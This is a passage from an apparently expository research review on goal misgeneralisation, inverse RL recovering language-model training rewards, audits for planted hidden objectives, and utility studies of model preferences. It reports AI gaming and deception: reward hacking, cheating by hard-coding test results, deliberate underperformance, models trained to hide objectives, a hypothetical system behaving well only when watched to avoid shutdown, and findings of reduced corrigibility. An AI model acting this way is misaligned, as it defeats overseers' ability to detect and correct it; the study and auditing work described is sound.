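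Agents trained in two stages also kept goals from the first stage. One agent learned to find blue diamonds and then red crosses. Afterwards it went for crosses, but its preference for blue objects and diamonds was still much stronger than that of an agent trained only on red crosses. The two-stage agents as a whole showed the same pattern. If the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to prefer that feature more strongly and learned less about the new feature.

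### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young wanted to predict these preferences from the training history alone. Their method, latent policy gradients, replaces a network of 4.8 million weights with ten hidden numbers, as many as there are colours and shapes. It then simulates how training would change those numbers.

1. Calculate the value of an object as v = φ · Sw. Here φ records the object's colour and shape, w is the list of hidden numbers, and the matrix S describes how quickly agents learn each feature and how much they confuse one feature with another.
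2. Convert this value into the probability P = eᵛ/(1 + eᵛ) that the agent reaches the object when it is the only one in the maze.
3. Simulate a stage of training by adjusting w in small steps to increase P + τh(P). The term h(P) is the entropy of P, which is largest when the outcome is most uncertain. It stops the simulated agent from becoming perfect, and the adjustments end when the goal's value reaches 1/τ.
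4. Start the next stage from the w that the last one produced.
5. Use the final values to predict the agent's choice between any two objects.

The matrix S, the number τ and the starting value of w contain 57 adjustable numbers in total. All 298 agents share them, and the software adjusts them until the predicted choices are as close as possible to the observed ones.

A simplified calculation shows why old goals persist. Suppose every feature starts at a value of zero and the agent never confuses features. Each stage then raises the value of the goal to 1/τ, which is 1.43 with the fitted τ. This increase is divided between the goal's two features in proportion to how quickly the agent learns them. The fitted learning strengths are 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds.

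| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.48 | 0 | 0.95 |
| Red diamond | 0.81 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.02 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

After the first stage in the last row, the agent already gives red a value of 0.81, so the value of a red cross has to rise by only 0.63 to reach 1.43. Crosses gain about two thirds of that increase and end up with less than half the value they would have had without the first stage. Diamonds keep their full value because the second stage contains none. In this simplified model, the agent would prefer a red diamond, worth 1.64, to the red cross on which it has just trained. Brown and Young's real agent with this history likewise valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on red crosses did.

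The full method predicted the preferred object in 87.71% of pairs that were not near-ties, compared with 77.28% for a version that used only the last stage of training. These figures are for the same data that Brown and Young used to fit the 57 numbers, but the average prediction error barely rose when they held out a quarter of the training histories. When they fitted the method only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the two-stage agents better than the last-stage version did. The order of the stages mattered less, since a version that treated both stages as simultaneous was correct in 87.10% of pairs. On a stricter measure, which ignores how often the agent reaches neither object, the full method's accuracy was 79.03%, compared with 71.69% for the last-stage version.

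Suppose engineers train an agent to fetch blue diamonds, then discover that blue diamonds are dangerous and retrain it to fetch red crosses. It does well when they test it in mazes with red crosses, but it will probably still pick up blue diamonds when it finds them. Its preferences are coherent, and someone who knew its history could predict many of them. Coherent preferences make it easier to describe what an agent or a language model pursues, but they are not evidence that its designers intended that goal.

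### Does the revealed or the internal objective predict better?

Hubinger and colleagues expected an optimiser's internal objective to predict its behaviour in new situations better than its revealed objective, because the system uses the internal objective to choose its actions. Tom Everitt, who now works at Google DeepMind, doubted this in an online discussion of their paper. He argued that a revealed objective can predict behaviour even if nothing inside the system searches for ways to achieve it. For example, a tree behaves as if it were maximising the sunlight on its leaves, and this description is useful whether or not the tree computes anything. He also argued that an internal objective can fail to predict behaviour. If an agent plans by searching for the highest return according to its own model of the world, and that model is wrong in a new environment, knowing the agent's objective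 will not reveal what it does.

One of the paper's authors replied, with some uncertainty, that any description of a system as pursuing an objective breaks down somewhere. If we know that the system evaluates X internally and acts on the result, we can expect the description to fail where the evaluation no longer connects properly to the rest of the system, for example because the world model is bad. If we know only that the system behaves as if it wanted X, we cannot say why the description works or when it will stop working. The author also suggested comparing how coherent the revealed preferences are in two kinds of agent. One kind estimates the value of each action and takes the action with the highest estimate, which is a rudimentary form of optimisation, while the other learns a policy directly.

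Brown and Young have since done half of this experiment. All of their agents learned a policy directly, and nobody had shown that the agents search for anything, but their preferences were coherent enough to predict nearly nine in ten held-out choices. This supports Everitt's first argument. However, the scores came from mazes with two objects, and each object in a held-out pair had appeared in other pairs. Observers could not have predicted the choices this well from recordings of the training mazes, because each agent met only a few of the 24 objects there. Observers can use a revealed objective to predict behaviour in the kinds of situation they have already sampled, but the dispute is mostly about situations they have not sampled.

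CoinRun provides some evidence for Everitt's second argument. The agent's network has two outputs: an actor, which chooses the moves, and a critic, which estimates how much reward is still to come and guides the actor's training. Langosco and colleagues found that the critic gave much higher values near the end of a level and that a coin made no discernible difference. When they made the wall at the end passable, the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, yet the actor went through the wall every time. Someone who had inferred the agent's goal from the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop before it. The critic does not choose moves, so it is not an internal objective in Hubinger and colleagues' sense. Inferring the goal from it would have been the mistake that the co-author warns about in the reply, because the critic's evaluation was not connected to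 the action.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for a goal that an agent does use. They studied one of Langosco and colleagues' mice, trained with the cheese somewhere in the top right-hand 5 × 5 squares. They collected about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the top right-hand corner split at some square. The mouse went to the cheese in 71.4% of them. Using three distances, such as the distance from that square to the cheese, the researchers could predict the mouse's choice 82.4% of the time. The mouse was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close in a straight line, even after they controlled for the length of the route. Mini and colleagues conclude that the mouse has several goals and that the situation determines which one it pursues.

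They then found that 11 of the 128 channels at one layer of the network tracked the position of the cheese. When they replaced the activity in these channels with activity from another maze, the mouse's most likely move changed in 40% of mazes if the cheese was in a different place in that other maze, but in only 11% if it was in the same place. By changing one number out of 32,768, they could often send the mouse to a spot with no cheese. They could not have worked out which number to change from any record of the mouse's behaviour. But they could not send it everywhere, and moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese.

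In later work, Everitt concedes much to the opposing view. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) examines what an observer can predict about a competent agent that maximises a known measure of success according to its own model of the world. In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows exactly what each does for its usual patients. It then has to treat patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two world models can make identical predictions about the usual patients but imply different best treatments for the new ones.

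The observer can at least narrow down the AI's estimate of the difference between the two treatments. If success lies between 0 and 1, the difference could be anything from −1 to 1. In the example, past behaviour limits it to between −0.4 and 0.8, which still leaves either treatment possible. These limits assume that the AI pursues the measure of success that the observer sees. If it has acquired a related goal instead, and the observer knows only that the two usually agree, the range widens to between −0.64 and 0.82. If the observer assumes nothing about how they are related, past behaviour doesn't narrow the original range of −1 to 1.

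Everitt seems right that a system can have a useful revealed objective without searching for anything, and that finding something that looks like an internal objective doesn't guarantee good predictions. But the co-author seems right that predicting behaviour in new situations requires some premise about what the system has internalised. Evidence from inside the system is one way to support that premise. The mouse is a difficult case for both views because it has no single goal, revealed or internal. Shah and colleagues allow for this by defining goals only relative to a setting, so a system can have one revealed objective in training and another in use.

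### What small agents leave open

Brown and Young used one small network design, one training algorithm and one type of maze, with at most two stages of training and a single run per agent. They also knew which features to measure, since each object in their mazes had a colour and a shape, and ten numbers were enough to describe what an agent might like about it. Nobody has a comparable list of features for requests people send to a chatbot, so it is unclear whether a similar method could predict the preferences of a large language model.

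These experiments also provide little evidence about how often goal misgeneralisation happens, because Shah and colleagues say they designed many of their examples to produce it. In one unplanned example, an agent had to visit coloured spheres in the right order and learned to follow an expert that knew the order. When they replaced the expert with a partner that always visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept following, even though it could observe its own score falling. They found something similar in Gopher, a language model from 2021 with 280 billion parameters. The examples in its prompt all asked the user for the values of two unknown quantities before doing a sum. Given a sum with no unknowns, such as 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. The failure can therefore occur beyond small visual agents, but two examples are too few to estimate how often it happens.

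Varying the coin's position in training fixed the problem in CoinRun because the researchers knew that the position mattered. In a larger world, thousands of things stay the same throughout training, and developers may not think to vary the one that matters. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) applies this point to honesty. It proves that a system that learns from a fallible evaluator may learn to say what the evaluator would approve of instead of what is true, even if every evaluation in training was correct. In that case the honest answer is always the approved one during training, just as the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

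Larger systems can also have more complicated beliefs. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) studies language models in grid worlds and notes that an agent may miss its goal simply because it is wrong about where things are. The researchers therefore decoded the map a model appeared to hold in its internal activity and judged its moves against both that map and the real grid.

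A more capable system might also recognise a test. Shah and colleagues describe two hypothetical systems that behave identically in training. One does what its designers want, while the other has a different goal but knows that people will shut it down if it misbehaves. Moving the coin exposed the CoinRun agents immediately because they couldn't recognise a test. The second system might go for the coin wherever the researchers put it, as long as it believed they were watching.

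## Experiments that recover a language model's training reward

The CoinRun researchers knew the training reward, so they could compare it with what their agents did after training. Several groups have run similar experiments with language models. They train a model on a known reward, hide the reward, and use IRL to reconstruct it from the model's text. If this works, an auditor could use the same method on a model whose training reward is secret.

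Text is in some ways an easier setting than a maze. The usual simplification treats the prompt as the state and the whole response as a single action, after which the episode ends. There are no later steps to discount and no uncertain dynamics, so the observer cannot make the mistakes about discounting or dynamics that caused serious problems in the theorems. Potential shaping only adds the same constant to the reward of every response to a given prompt, so it never changes which response is best. But the number of possible responses is enormous, and the observer sees only a few for each prompt.

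### A reward from the difference between two models

Engineers who use RLHF rarely let it change a language model freely. They usually maximise the expected reward minus a penalty for moving away from the model they started with, the baseline:

expected R(x, y) − β × KL(π, π₀)

Here x is the prompt and y the response. The KL divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities π have moved from the baseline's probabilities π₀, and β sets the price of moving. (A high β therefore means less change, unlike the rationality β of earlier sections.) The policy that maximises this quantity is

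π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward:

R(x, y) = β log(π(y | x)/π₀(y | x)) + β log Z(x).

The last term is the same for every response to a given prompt. Apart from that constant, the reward is β times the logarithm of how many times more likely training made the response. The method in *IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) is based on this log ratio. The table shows how it works for a prompt with only three possible responses.

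| Response | Baseline model | Trained model | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite answer | 50% | 70% | 0.34 |
| Curt answer | 30% | 28% | −0.07 |
| Insult | 20% | 2% | −2.30 |

If β is 1, the polite answer earned 0.41 more reward than the curt one and 2.64 more than the insult. If β is 0.1, the same percentages imply gaps of 0.04 and 0.26, so again the observer can't determine the scale without knowing β.

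Beigi and colleagues estimate the log ratio from samples alone, without access to either model's probabilities. For each prompt they take one response from the trained model and several from the baseline (usually four), and train a network to pick out the trained model's response. The network gives each response a score, and the probability it assigns to response i is

exp(scoreᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(scoreⱼ).

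The contrastive loss is minus the logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct response. An example with two candidates, the polite answer and the insult, shows why the scores end up as rewards. If the polite answer came from the trained model, the probability of seeing this pair is 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.14. If the insult did, the probability is 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01. The odds are 14 to 1, so a network that guesses as well as possible scores the polite answer log 14 = 2.64 higher, which is the gap in reward at β = 1. Z(x) cancels because both candidates answer the same prompt. Beigi and colleagues prove that unlimited data of this kind would determine the scores up to a constant for each prompt.

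The formula assumes that training reached the optimum. If training stopped early, the log ratio reflects only the progress made and understates the reward. The log ratio also leaves out any behavior that training didn't change. If the model flatters users in 40% of chats both before and after training, the inferred reward neither favors nor penalizes flattery, and an auditor who reads it will miss the problem. When developers train a model in several stages, the log ratios of the stages add up, so comparing the final model with the original gives a mixture of all the stages' rewards.

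A log ratio also exists for any two models that can produce the same responses, including models from different companies with no training data in common. Like the bottle cap's objective, it fits whatever happened, so reinforcement learning on it would turn the first model into the second even though nobody ever used it as a reward.

### The four experiments

*Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) was an early attempt that used two small open models, Pythia 70M and Pythia 410M (70 and 410 million parameters). The known reward came from a toxicity classifier, which scores how offensive a text is, and was higher for less toxic text. The researchers then applied maximum margin IRL by adding a single linear layer to the model's internal representation of a text and training it to score non-toxic texts above toxic ones. Pairs scored in the wrong order incurred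 double the penalty.

Two later studies with several researchers in common compare the trained model's and the baseline's responses to the same prompt. *The Alignment Auditor* (Bou, Patel and colleagues, 2025) used Bayesian IRL to infer a distribution over rewards. *Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) gave extra weight to "failures", the pairs of responses that the recovered reward puts in the wrong order or scores almost equally.

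| Study | Models | Known reward | Method | Main test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues | Pythia 70M and 410M | Toxicity classifier | Maximum margin | Sort 500 labelled comments |
| Bou and colleagues | Seven models, 70M to 8 billion parameters | Toxicity classifier, and a helpfulness model in a second task | Bayesian | Pick the trained model's response from a pair |
| Patel and colleagues | Four models, 135M to 410M | Toxicity classifier | Maximum margin and maximum entropy, with extra weight on failures | Sort texts, and measure the distance from the known reward |
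| Beigi and colleagues | Llama 2 7B | Five published reward models | Contrastive | Correlation with the known reward |

All four groups also trained a new model on the reward they had recovered.

### How close the recovered rewards came

Joselowitz and colleagues report different accuracies in different parts of their paper. The abstract gives "up to 85%", while the main text gives 84.15% for the 70M model and 88.52% for the 410M model. According to the appendix, the 70M reward correctly classified 50% of the toxic test comments and 99.2% of the non-toxic ones, while the 410M reward correctly classified 95.2% and 74.0%. The test set contained 250 comments of each kind, so overall accuracy was 74.6% for the 70M reward and 84.6% for the 410M reward. The 84.6% agrees with the abstract, but they do not explain why the accuracies in the main text are higher.

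These figures all measure agreement with human labels, although the aim was to recover the classifier. The 410M reward agreed with the classifier on only 72.0% of the test comments, less often than it agreed with the labels. The training data probably explain this. The researchers drew their examples from 1,500 labeled online comments, half toxic and half not, to stand in for a model's output before and after perfect training. A linear layer trained on those comments would probably have learned much the same thing even if nobody had trained the language model.

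Joselowitz and colleagues also tried demonstrations from a poor training run, in which toxicity had hardly changed. The reward recovered from the 70M model classified every test comment as non-toxic, and the one from the 410M model identified 18.4% of the toxic ones. They suggest that IRL could therefore help diagnose poor training. But an auditor who recovers a useless reward can't tell from it whether the training or the inference failed.

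Bou and colleagues used real pairs of outputs. Their recovered reward scored the trained model's response above the baseline's in 75.2% of pairs for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model and 77.3% for an 8-billion-parameter one. Guessing would give 50%. In the helpfulness task, the figures were 72.5% and 72.9%.

A training reward has to rank one model's responses, which is harder than telling two models apart. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, learned a reward that separated GPT-5.1's demonstrations from a smaller model's responses. It ranked a random demonstration above a random response 83% of the time for answers meant for adults and 91% for answers meant for children. When they used it to choose the best of 16 responses from the smaller model, the chosen response beat a random one in only 58.2% of comparisons, excluding ties. They suspect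 that the 16 responses were too similar for choosing to help much.

Patel and colleagues measured the distance between the recovered and known rewards with a simple metric related to STARC. They shifted each set of scores to an average of zero, scaled both to the same total size and added up the absolute differences. The result lies between 0 and 2. If the scores followed a bell curve, unrelated rewards would be about 1.4 apart, and a distance of 0.63 would mean a correlation of about 0.8. The table gives their results for Pythia 410M, where F1 measures how well each reward separates toxic from non-toxic text (1 is perfect).

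| Method | F1 | Distance from the known reward |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum margin | 0.747 | 0.686 |
| Maximum entropy | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Maximum entropy, with failures found using toxicity labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Maximum entropy, with failures found from the recovered reward alone | 0.802 | 0.822 |

In the paper's table, the version without labels sorted texts most accurately but ended up further from the known reward than ordinary maximum entropy IRL, although the paper's text says it came closest. High sorting accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a method has recovered the reward.

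Patel and colleagues also prove that stricter requirements on failures shrink the set of rewards that fit. Almost any added requirement does this, and it helps only if the smaller set still contains the true reward. A trained model samples its responses at random, so its response is sometimes more toxic than the baseline's, and the true reward then scores the baseline's response higher. The method counts such a pair as a failure and requires the opposite ranking, which excludes the true reward. This may be why the version without labels moved away from the true reward.

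The contrastive method did best at recovering the training reward. Beigi and colleagues found rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.89 between recovered and known rewards across the five reward models. (Their introduction gives "at least 0.89" for all five, but only the best reached 0.89.) The two rewards agreed on which of two responses was better 84% to 88% of the time, and their top tenths overlapped by 89% to 93%. The correlation rose from 0.79 with 5,000 pairs to 0.89 with 50,000, and doubling the data again did not improve it.

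All of these comparisons use the training objective as the correct answer, but IRL infers the revealed objective. If IRL worked perfectly on a CoinRun agent in levels where the coin had been moved, it would return a reward for reaching the right-hand end, which would be scored as an error. Similarly, if a language model had learned an objective other than its training reward, a correct inference would get a low score. The experiments can't distinguish that correct inference from a mistake, though the training and revealed objectives probably differ little for toxicity when the test prompts resemble the training prompts.

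### A narrower range of rewards

Joselowitz and colleagues kept the recovered reward from each of 60 rounds of fitting the 70M model. Eight of the 60 rewards had an F1 above 0.80, but some of these mainly penalised toxic text and others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. The language model had only one training reward, so this variety comes from the ambiguity of the inference and is not evidence of how people differ. The researchers nevertheless consider it a strength, because they believe it reflects the range of human preferences.

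Bou and colleagues try to measure and reduce this ambiguity. They start from a bell-shaped prior over the weights of a linear reward and treat each pair as a noisy choice of the trained model's response over the baseline's. They split the pairs into five rounds and use each round's result as the prior for the next. They measure ambiguity by the log determinant of the weights' covariance matrix, which falls as the distribution narrows. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama, this value was −196 after single-round inference and −897 after five rounds.

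The fall looks large because the measure adds up contributions from every weight. The model's internal representation has 2,048 dimensions, so the typical weight's standard deviation fell by about 16%. Accuracy on pairs was 76.0% with one round and 75.2% with five.

The narrowing of the distribution is also weak evidence that it has settled on the right reward. Bou and colleagues say a widening distribution would indicate conflicting evidence, but with their method the best-fitting variance of each weight can only fall or stay the same as pairs are added, whichever response the trained model produced. Pairs with randomly swapped labels would also narrow the distribution, around a reward of zero for every response.

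The variance of the inferred reward is more useful for flagging individual texts. Bou and colleagues inserted irrelevant keywords into some prompts and tested which signals identified the resulting responses. The variance was higher for a response to an altered prompt than for one to an unaltered prompt 86% to 88% of the time. The average inferred reward distinguished the two about 63% to 70% of the time, and the toxicity classifier did so 55% to 58% of the time, which is close to chance.

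The variance also had a correlation of 0.989 with a response's distance from the training data, which follows almost directly from the method's assumptions. With a linear reward and independent weights, the variance is a weighted sum of squared features, and Bou and colleagues had rescaled each feature to measure how far a text is from average. An auditor can therefore learn from high variance that a text is unusual and that the inferred reward is unreliable for it, but not whether the language model itself relies on the keyword.

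### Training a new model on the recovered reward

As a final test, the four groups return to the baseline, train it on the recovered reward, and check whether the resulting model behaves like the one they trained on the known reward.

| Experiment | Measure | Baseline | Known reward | Recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joselowitz and colleagues, 70M | Probability of toxic text | 12.4% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
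| Joselowitz and colleagues, 410M | Probability of toxic text | 23.7% | 22.2% | 22.3% |
| Beigi and colleagues | Share of comparisons won against the original trained model | 18.2% | 50% | 48.1% |

In Patel and colleagues' version, 4% of the output was toxic after training on the known reward, 6% with their method and 9% with standard IRL.

Training a model on a recovered reward can expose faults that the reward's accuracy on pairs does not reveal. When Bou and colleagues trained a model on the reward from the first round, it avoided toxic words by producing fragments such as "Edit. And". Rewards from later rounds led to fluent text and reduced toxicity about as much as the known reward did, even though accuracy on pairs was nearly the same with one round as with five.

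But a model that behaves like the original could have learned from a different reward. Joselowitz and colleagues' 70M model is the clearest example. Its recovered reward identified only half of the toxic test comments, yet training on it reduced toxicity slightly more than training on the known reward did. The test therefore did not reveal that the two rewards differ on many comments. The 410M row is even less informative, because training on the known reward hardly changed that model.

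Beigi and colleagues' results show that a model's behaviour can be reproduced without recovering an explicit reward. They compared their method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour the original trained model's responses over the baseline's without fitting a separate reward model. DPO reproduced the original slightly better, winning 49.6% of comparisons. Beigi and colleagues also cite the small KL divergence between the retrained models and the originals, 0.021 to 0.034, as evidence that they match. In the comparison with DPO, though, the untrained baseline's divergence from the original was only 0.046, and retraining on the recovered reward roughly halved this, to 0.024.

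The penalty for moving away from the baseline makes agreement more likely because it keeps both models near the same starting point. Agreement also depends on the test prompts. Suppose the known reward penalises insults in every language, and the recovered reward penalises them only in English. Models trained on the two rewards would look similar if tested only on English prompts. Retraining can therefore show only that a recovered reward is good enough for the kind of prompt tested.

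### What the researchers already knew

An auditor of an unfamiliar model would have less information than these researchers did. Joselowitz and colleagues gave their method comments that people had already sorted by toxicity. Bou and colleagues and Patel and colleagues sorted their pairs only by which model had produced each response, but they chose prompts likely to bring out toxic text. Patel and colleagues tested how much this matters by changing the share of pairs in which only the baseline's response was toxic. With few such pairs, every method did worse, and theirs could do worse than standard IRL. An auditor who did not suspect toxicity might have chosen prompts about an unrelated topic, such as cooking, and recovered very little of the reward.

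Beigi and colleagues need the baseline model, which a company may not release. They don't sort by topic, and they don't need the known reward or the training logs. Their method for detecting reward hacking, where a model exploits faults in its reward, requires more than the baseline model.

1. They break the reward network's internal activity into several thousand or more possible features, of which only a few are active for any one response. The last layer is linear, so the reward is a sum of the features' contributions.
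2. They collect 100 to 500 responses that they know to be hacked, such as answers padded to earn a higher score.
3. For each feature, they compare its average contribution on those responses with its usual contribution, and flag it if the difference is more than two standard deviations.

Suppose a feature for unnecessary caveats contributes 0.5 on hacked responses and 0.1 in general, with a standard deviation of 0.15. The method flags this feature because its contribution on hacked responses is 2.7 standard deviations above normal. A feature for answering the question might contribute 2.1 on hacked responses and 2.0 in general, with a standard deviation of 0.8. This feature contributes more to the total reward, but the method does not flag it because the difference is only 0.125 standard deviations.

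For overlong answers, the method flagged 22 features, which the researchers grouped under verbosity, restatement, caveats and padding. Across three kinds of hacking, the total contribution of the flagged features was higher for hacked responses than for others 86% to 91% of the time, compared with 68% to 72% for the original reward score. Beigi and colleagues then retrained the model with a penalty on the flagged features. Refusals of harmless requests fell from 23.4% to 8.2%, while refusals of harmful ones rose from 89.8% to 91.2%.

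These results are impressive, but whoever collected the hacked examples had already judged padding to be a fault. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits the method to kinds of hacking that somebody has already recognised.

### A perfect copy of a faulty reward

If IRL recovered a training reward exactly, the result would include every mistake in that reward. We can roughly estimate how large such mistakes can be from Joselowitz and colleagues' data. One of their recovered rewards classed all 500 test comments as non-toxic. The classifier used as the training reward agreed on 64.2% of them, so it also classed 321 comments as non-toxic. People had labelled at least 71 of those as toxic, so a perfect copy of the classifier would miss at least 28% of the toxic comments in the test set.

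One comment in Joselowitz and colleagues' data tells another Wikipedia editor to stop changing a page and calls him a prick. The classifier that supplied the training reward scored it 1.28, on the non-toxic side, while the reward recovered from the 410M model scored it −8.74. The recovered score is better for penalising insults, but it is an error if the aim is to find out what the language model was trained on. Joselowitz and colleagues report that their larger model's recovered reward slightly outperformed the true one at recognising toxicity, which it could do only by differing from the true reward.

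Testing whether a reward has been recovered is therefore separate from testing whether it is a good one. To test recovery, researchers measure the distance between the inferred reward and the one used in training, which is zero for a perfect match. To test whether the training reward is good, someone has to compare it with the intended objective and then judge whether that objective is worth having. The classifier that supplied the training reward can't be the standard for this second test, because it is what's being judged. Even a flawless toxicity classifier would leave out most of what people want from a chatbot. For example, it would correctly rate a model that produces only "Edit. And" as non-toxic.

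### Searching for a planted objective

In the IRL experiments, the researchers knew roughly what kind of reward they were looking for. Samuel Marks and colleagues removed this advantage in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to exploit systematic biases in RLHF reward models and to conceal this objective. Four teams who did not know the objective then investigated the model, and three of them found it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) provides a public copy of the model so that others can test their auditing methods on it.

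The teams succeeded if they could say what the objective was, whereas IRL has to assign a numerical reward to every response. "It exploits the biases of reward models" would be a correct answer in the game, but no one could calculate a STARC distance from it. However, a team could reach that answer without being told which prompts to use or which responses to compare.

Teams of people are expensive, and nobody can repeat the game with players who already know the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes automated auditors instead, one of which found seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. *AuditBench* tests automated auditors on a larger scale, using 56 models based on Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions or inventing citations.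 The researchers also trained the models not to confess. An AI agent investigates each model, makes ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right.

The agent's success rate depended heavily on its tools and its access to the model.

| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus many varied raw texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2% |
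| Chat, plus many replies with the opening words already supplied | 51.6% |
| Chat, plus changes to internal activity intended to make the model more honest | 22.3% |

In the second, third and fourth rows, another language model wrote the varied inputs. These three methods don't need access to the model's internal activity, and they all did better than every tool that used it. Internal access did help in some cases. On one group of models, the agent found a bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 14 of 16 with a tool that describes internal activity in words. In an earlier game run by Jordan Taylor and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that deliberately underperformed.

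The agent's success also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Averaged over the tools, it succeeded in 51.3% of runs on the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it. The average fell to 22.2% on the hardest models, which had learned it from example chats and had the stronger training against confession. No tool improved on ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points on these models. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that even they may be easier to audit than models whose faults arise more diffusely in training.

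The choice of prompts matters as much for IRL as for any other audit, as one planted behaviour shows. The model gives only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic and treats everyone else normally. The agent rarely found this through ordinary chat. When it used a tool that made the model write user messages, the model wrote messages from users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on the method used to plant it. An auditor who estimated a log-ratio reward from ordinary users' prompts would probably miss the behaviour too, because the trained model and its baseline would respond to those prompts in much the same way.

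The agent sometimes had evidence of a behaviour but still failed to identify it. In a model that cheats on programming problems by hard-coding the expected test results, one tool found internal features for the input and output formats of competitive programming. The agent then asked general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Someone reading a recovered reward, even one broken into labelled features, would also have to infer the behaviour from that evidence.

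Finding a behaviour also does not settle whether developers should remove it. One of the 14 planted behaviours is a strong concern for animal welfare, which leads the model to withhold information from users who might harm animals. The agent identified it in 60 of 64 runs using chat alone. Some developers would want to train this behaviour out, while others might be content to keep it.

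## Studies of the choices language models make

In the experiments above, the researchers already knew the reward or planted behaviour. Outsiders who examine a commercial chatbot don't know its training reward and may have no baseline model to compare it with. Several groups therefore study a language model roughly as an economist studies a shopper. They offer it pairs of options, record what it picks, and fit a utility function, which assigns scores to the options that account for the picks.

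### Fitting a utility function to answers

Many of these studies use a model of choice that goes back to Thurstone's work of 1927. It assumes that the utility of an outcome varies from one judgement to the next, following a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z.

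Suppose a language model picks a kayak over a coffee mug in 84% of trials, and $5,000 over the kayak in 69%. If every outcome has a variance of ½, the square root equals 1, and the gaps between the means must be 1.0 and 0.5. The money's mean is then 1.5 above the mug's, so the formula predicts that the language model will pick the money over the mug 93% of the time. Researchers can test this prediction against the language model's actual choices between the two, because they did not use those choices to fit the means. If the language model usually picked the mug over the money, its preferences would form a cycle, and no set of means could fit all three results.

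Each answer is a single action, as in the experiments on recovering a training reward, so the observer avoids the problems with dynamics and discounting that arise when IRL is applied to sequences of actions. But the scores are for described outcomes that never happen, whereas the maze agents reached the objects they chose. The method also assumes that the language model tends to pick what it prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann's reward-avoider, with every score reversed, would give the same answers.

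### Utility Engineering

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, applied this method to 23 models, including GPT-4o. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%". Each prompt presented two outcomes as observations about the world, asked which implied state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers asked each question ten times in each order. The outcomes form 124,750 pairs, so their software asked about roughly 9,000, favouring pairs with similar scores and outcomes it had rarely sampled.

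More capable models gave more coherent answers. In the most capable models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, whereas coin-flipping would produce 25%. Mazeika and colleagues report in the conference version of the paper that the fitted utilities predicted GPT-4o's more frequent choice in 92.0% of held-out pairs, compared with 50.3% for a program that answered at random. Across models, this accuracy correlated at 0.76 with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

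These utilities predict GPT-4o's answers to questions that the researchers held back, whereas the bottle cap's objective fits whatever the cap does and predicts nothing. So GPT-4o does have a revealed objective, at least for questions of this form.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the utilities behave as decision theory requires. The utility of a gamble should equal the average utility of its possible results, and larger models came closer to this. The equality held approximately even when the prompt gave no probabilities. The utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 presidential election, for example, was close to the average over individual candidates. Larger models also rated intermediate steps, such as working hard for a promotion, more in line with the outcomes those steps lead to. This pattern disappeared when the researchers replaced the probabilities with unrealistic ones.

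In a further test, models answered open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire in a particular museum. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This shows that the utilities apply beyond the "A" or "B" format, but the choices are still hypothetical.

### Exchange rates between lives

Some of the preferences were disturbing. To compare lives in different countries, Mazeika and colleagues fitted a curve for each country,

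U(N) = a ln N + b,

where N is the number of people saved from a terminal illness. If the curves for Japan and the United States have the same slope a, one Japanese life is worth exp((b_Japan − b_US)/a) American lives. GPT-4o's answers implied a rate of roughly ten to one. They also implied that one atheist's life was worth about ten Christian lives, and that GPT-4o's own wellbeing was worth more than that of a middle-class American. Mazeika and colleagues note that the same model may deny such preferences when someone asks about them directly.

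Mazeika and colleagues also described futures in which a model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. Larger models scored these futures lower the more strongly they held the original preference. The researchers interpret this as a decline in corrigibility, or willingness to accept changes to one's values, but add that it does not show that current models actively resist such changes. More reassuringly, larger models gave lower scores to outcomes that would give an AI coercive power.

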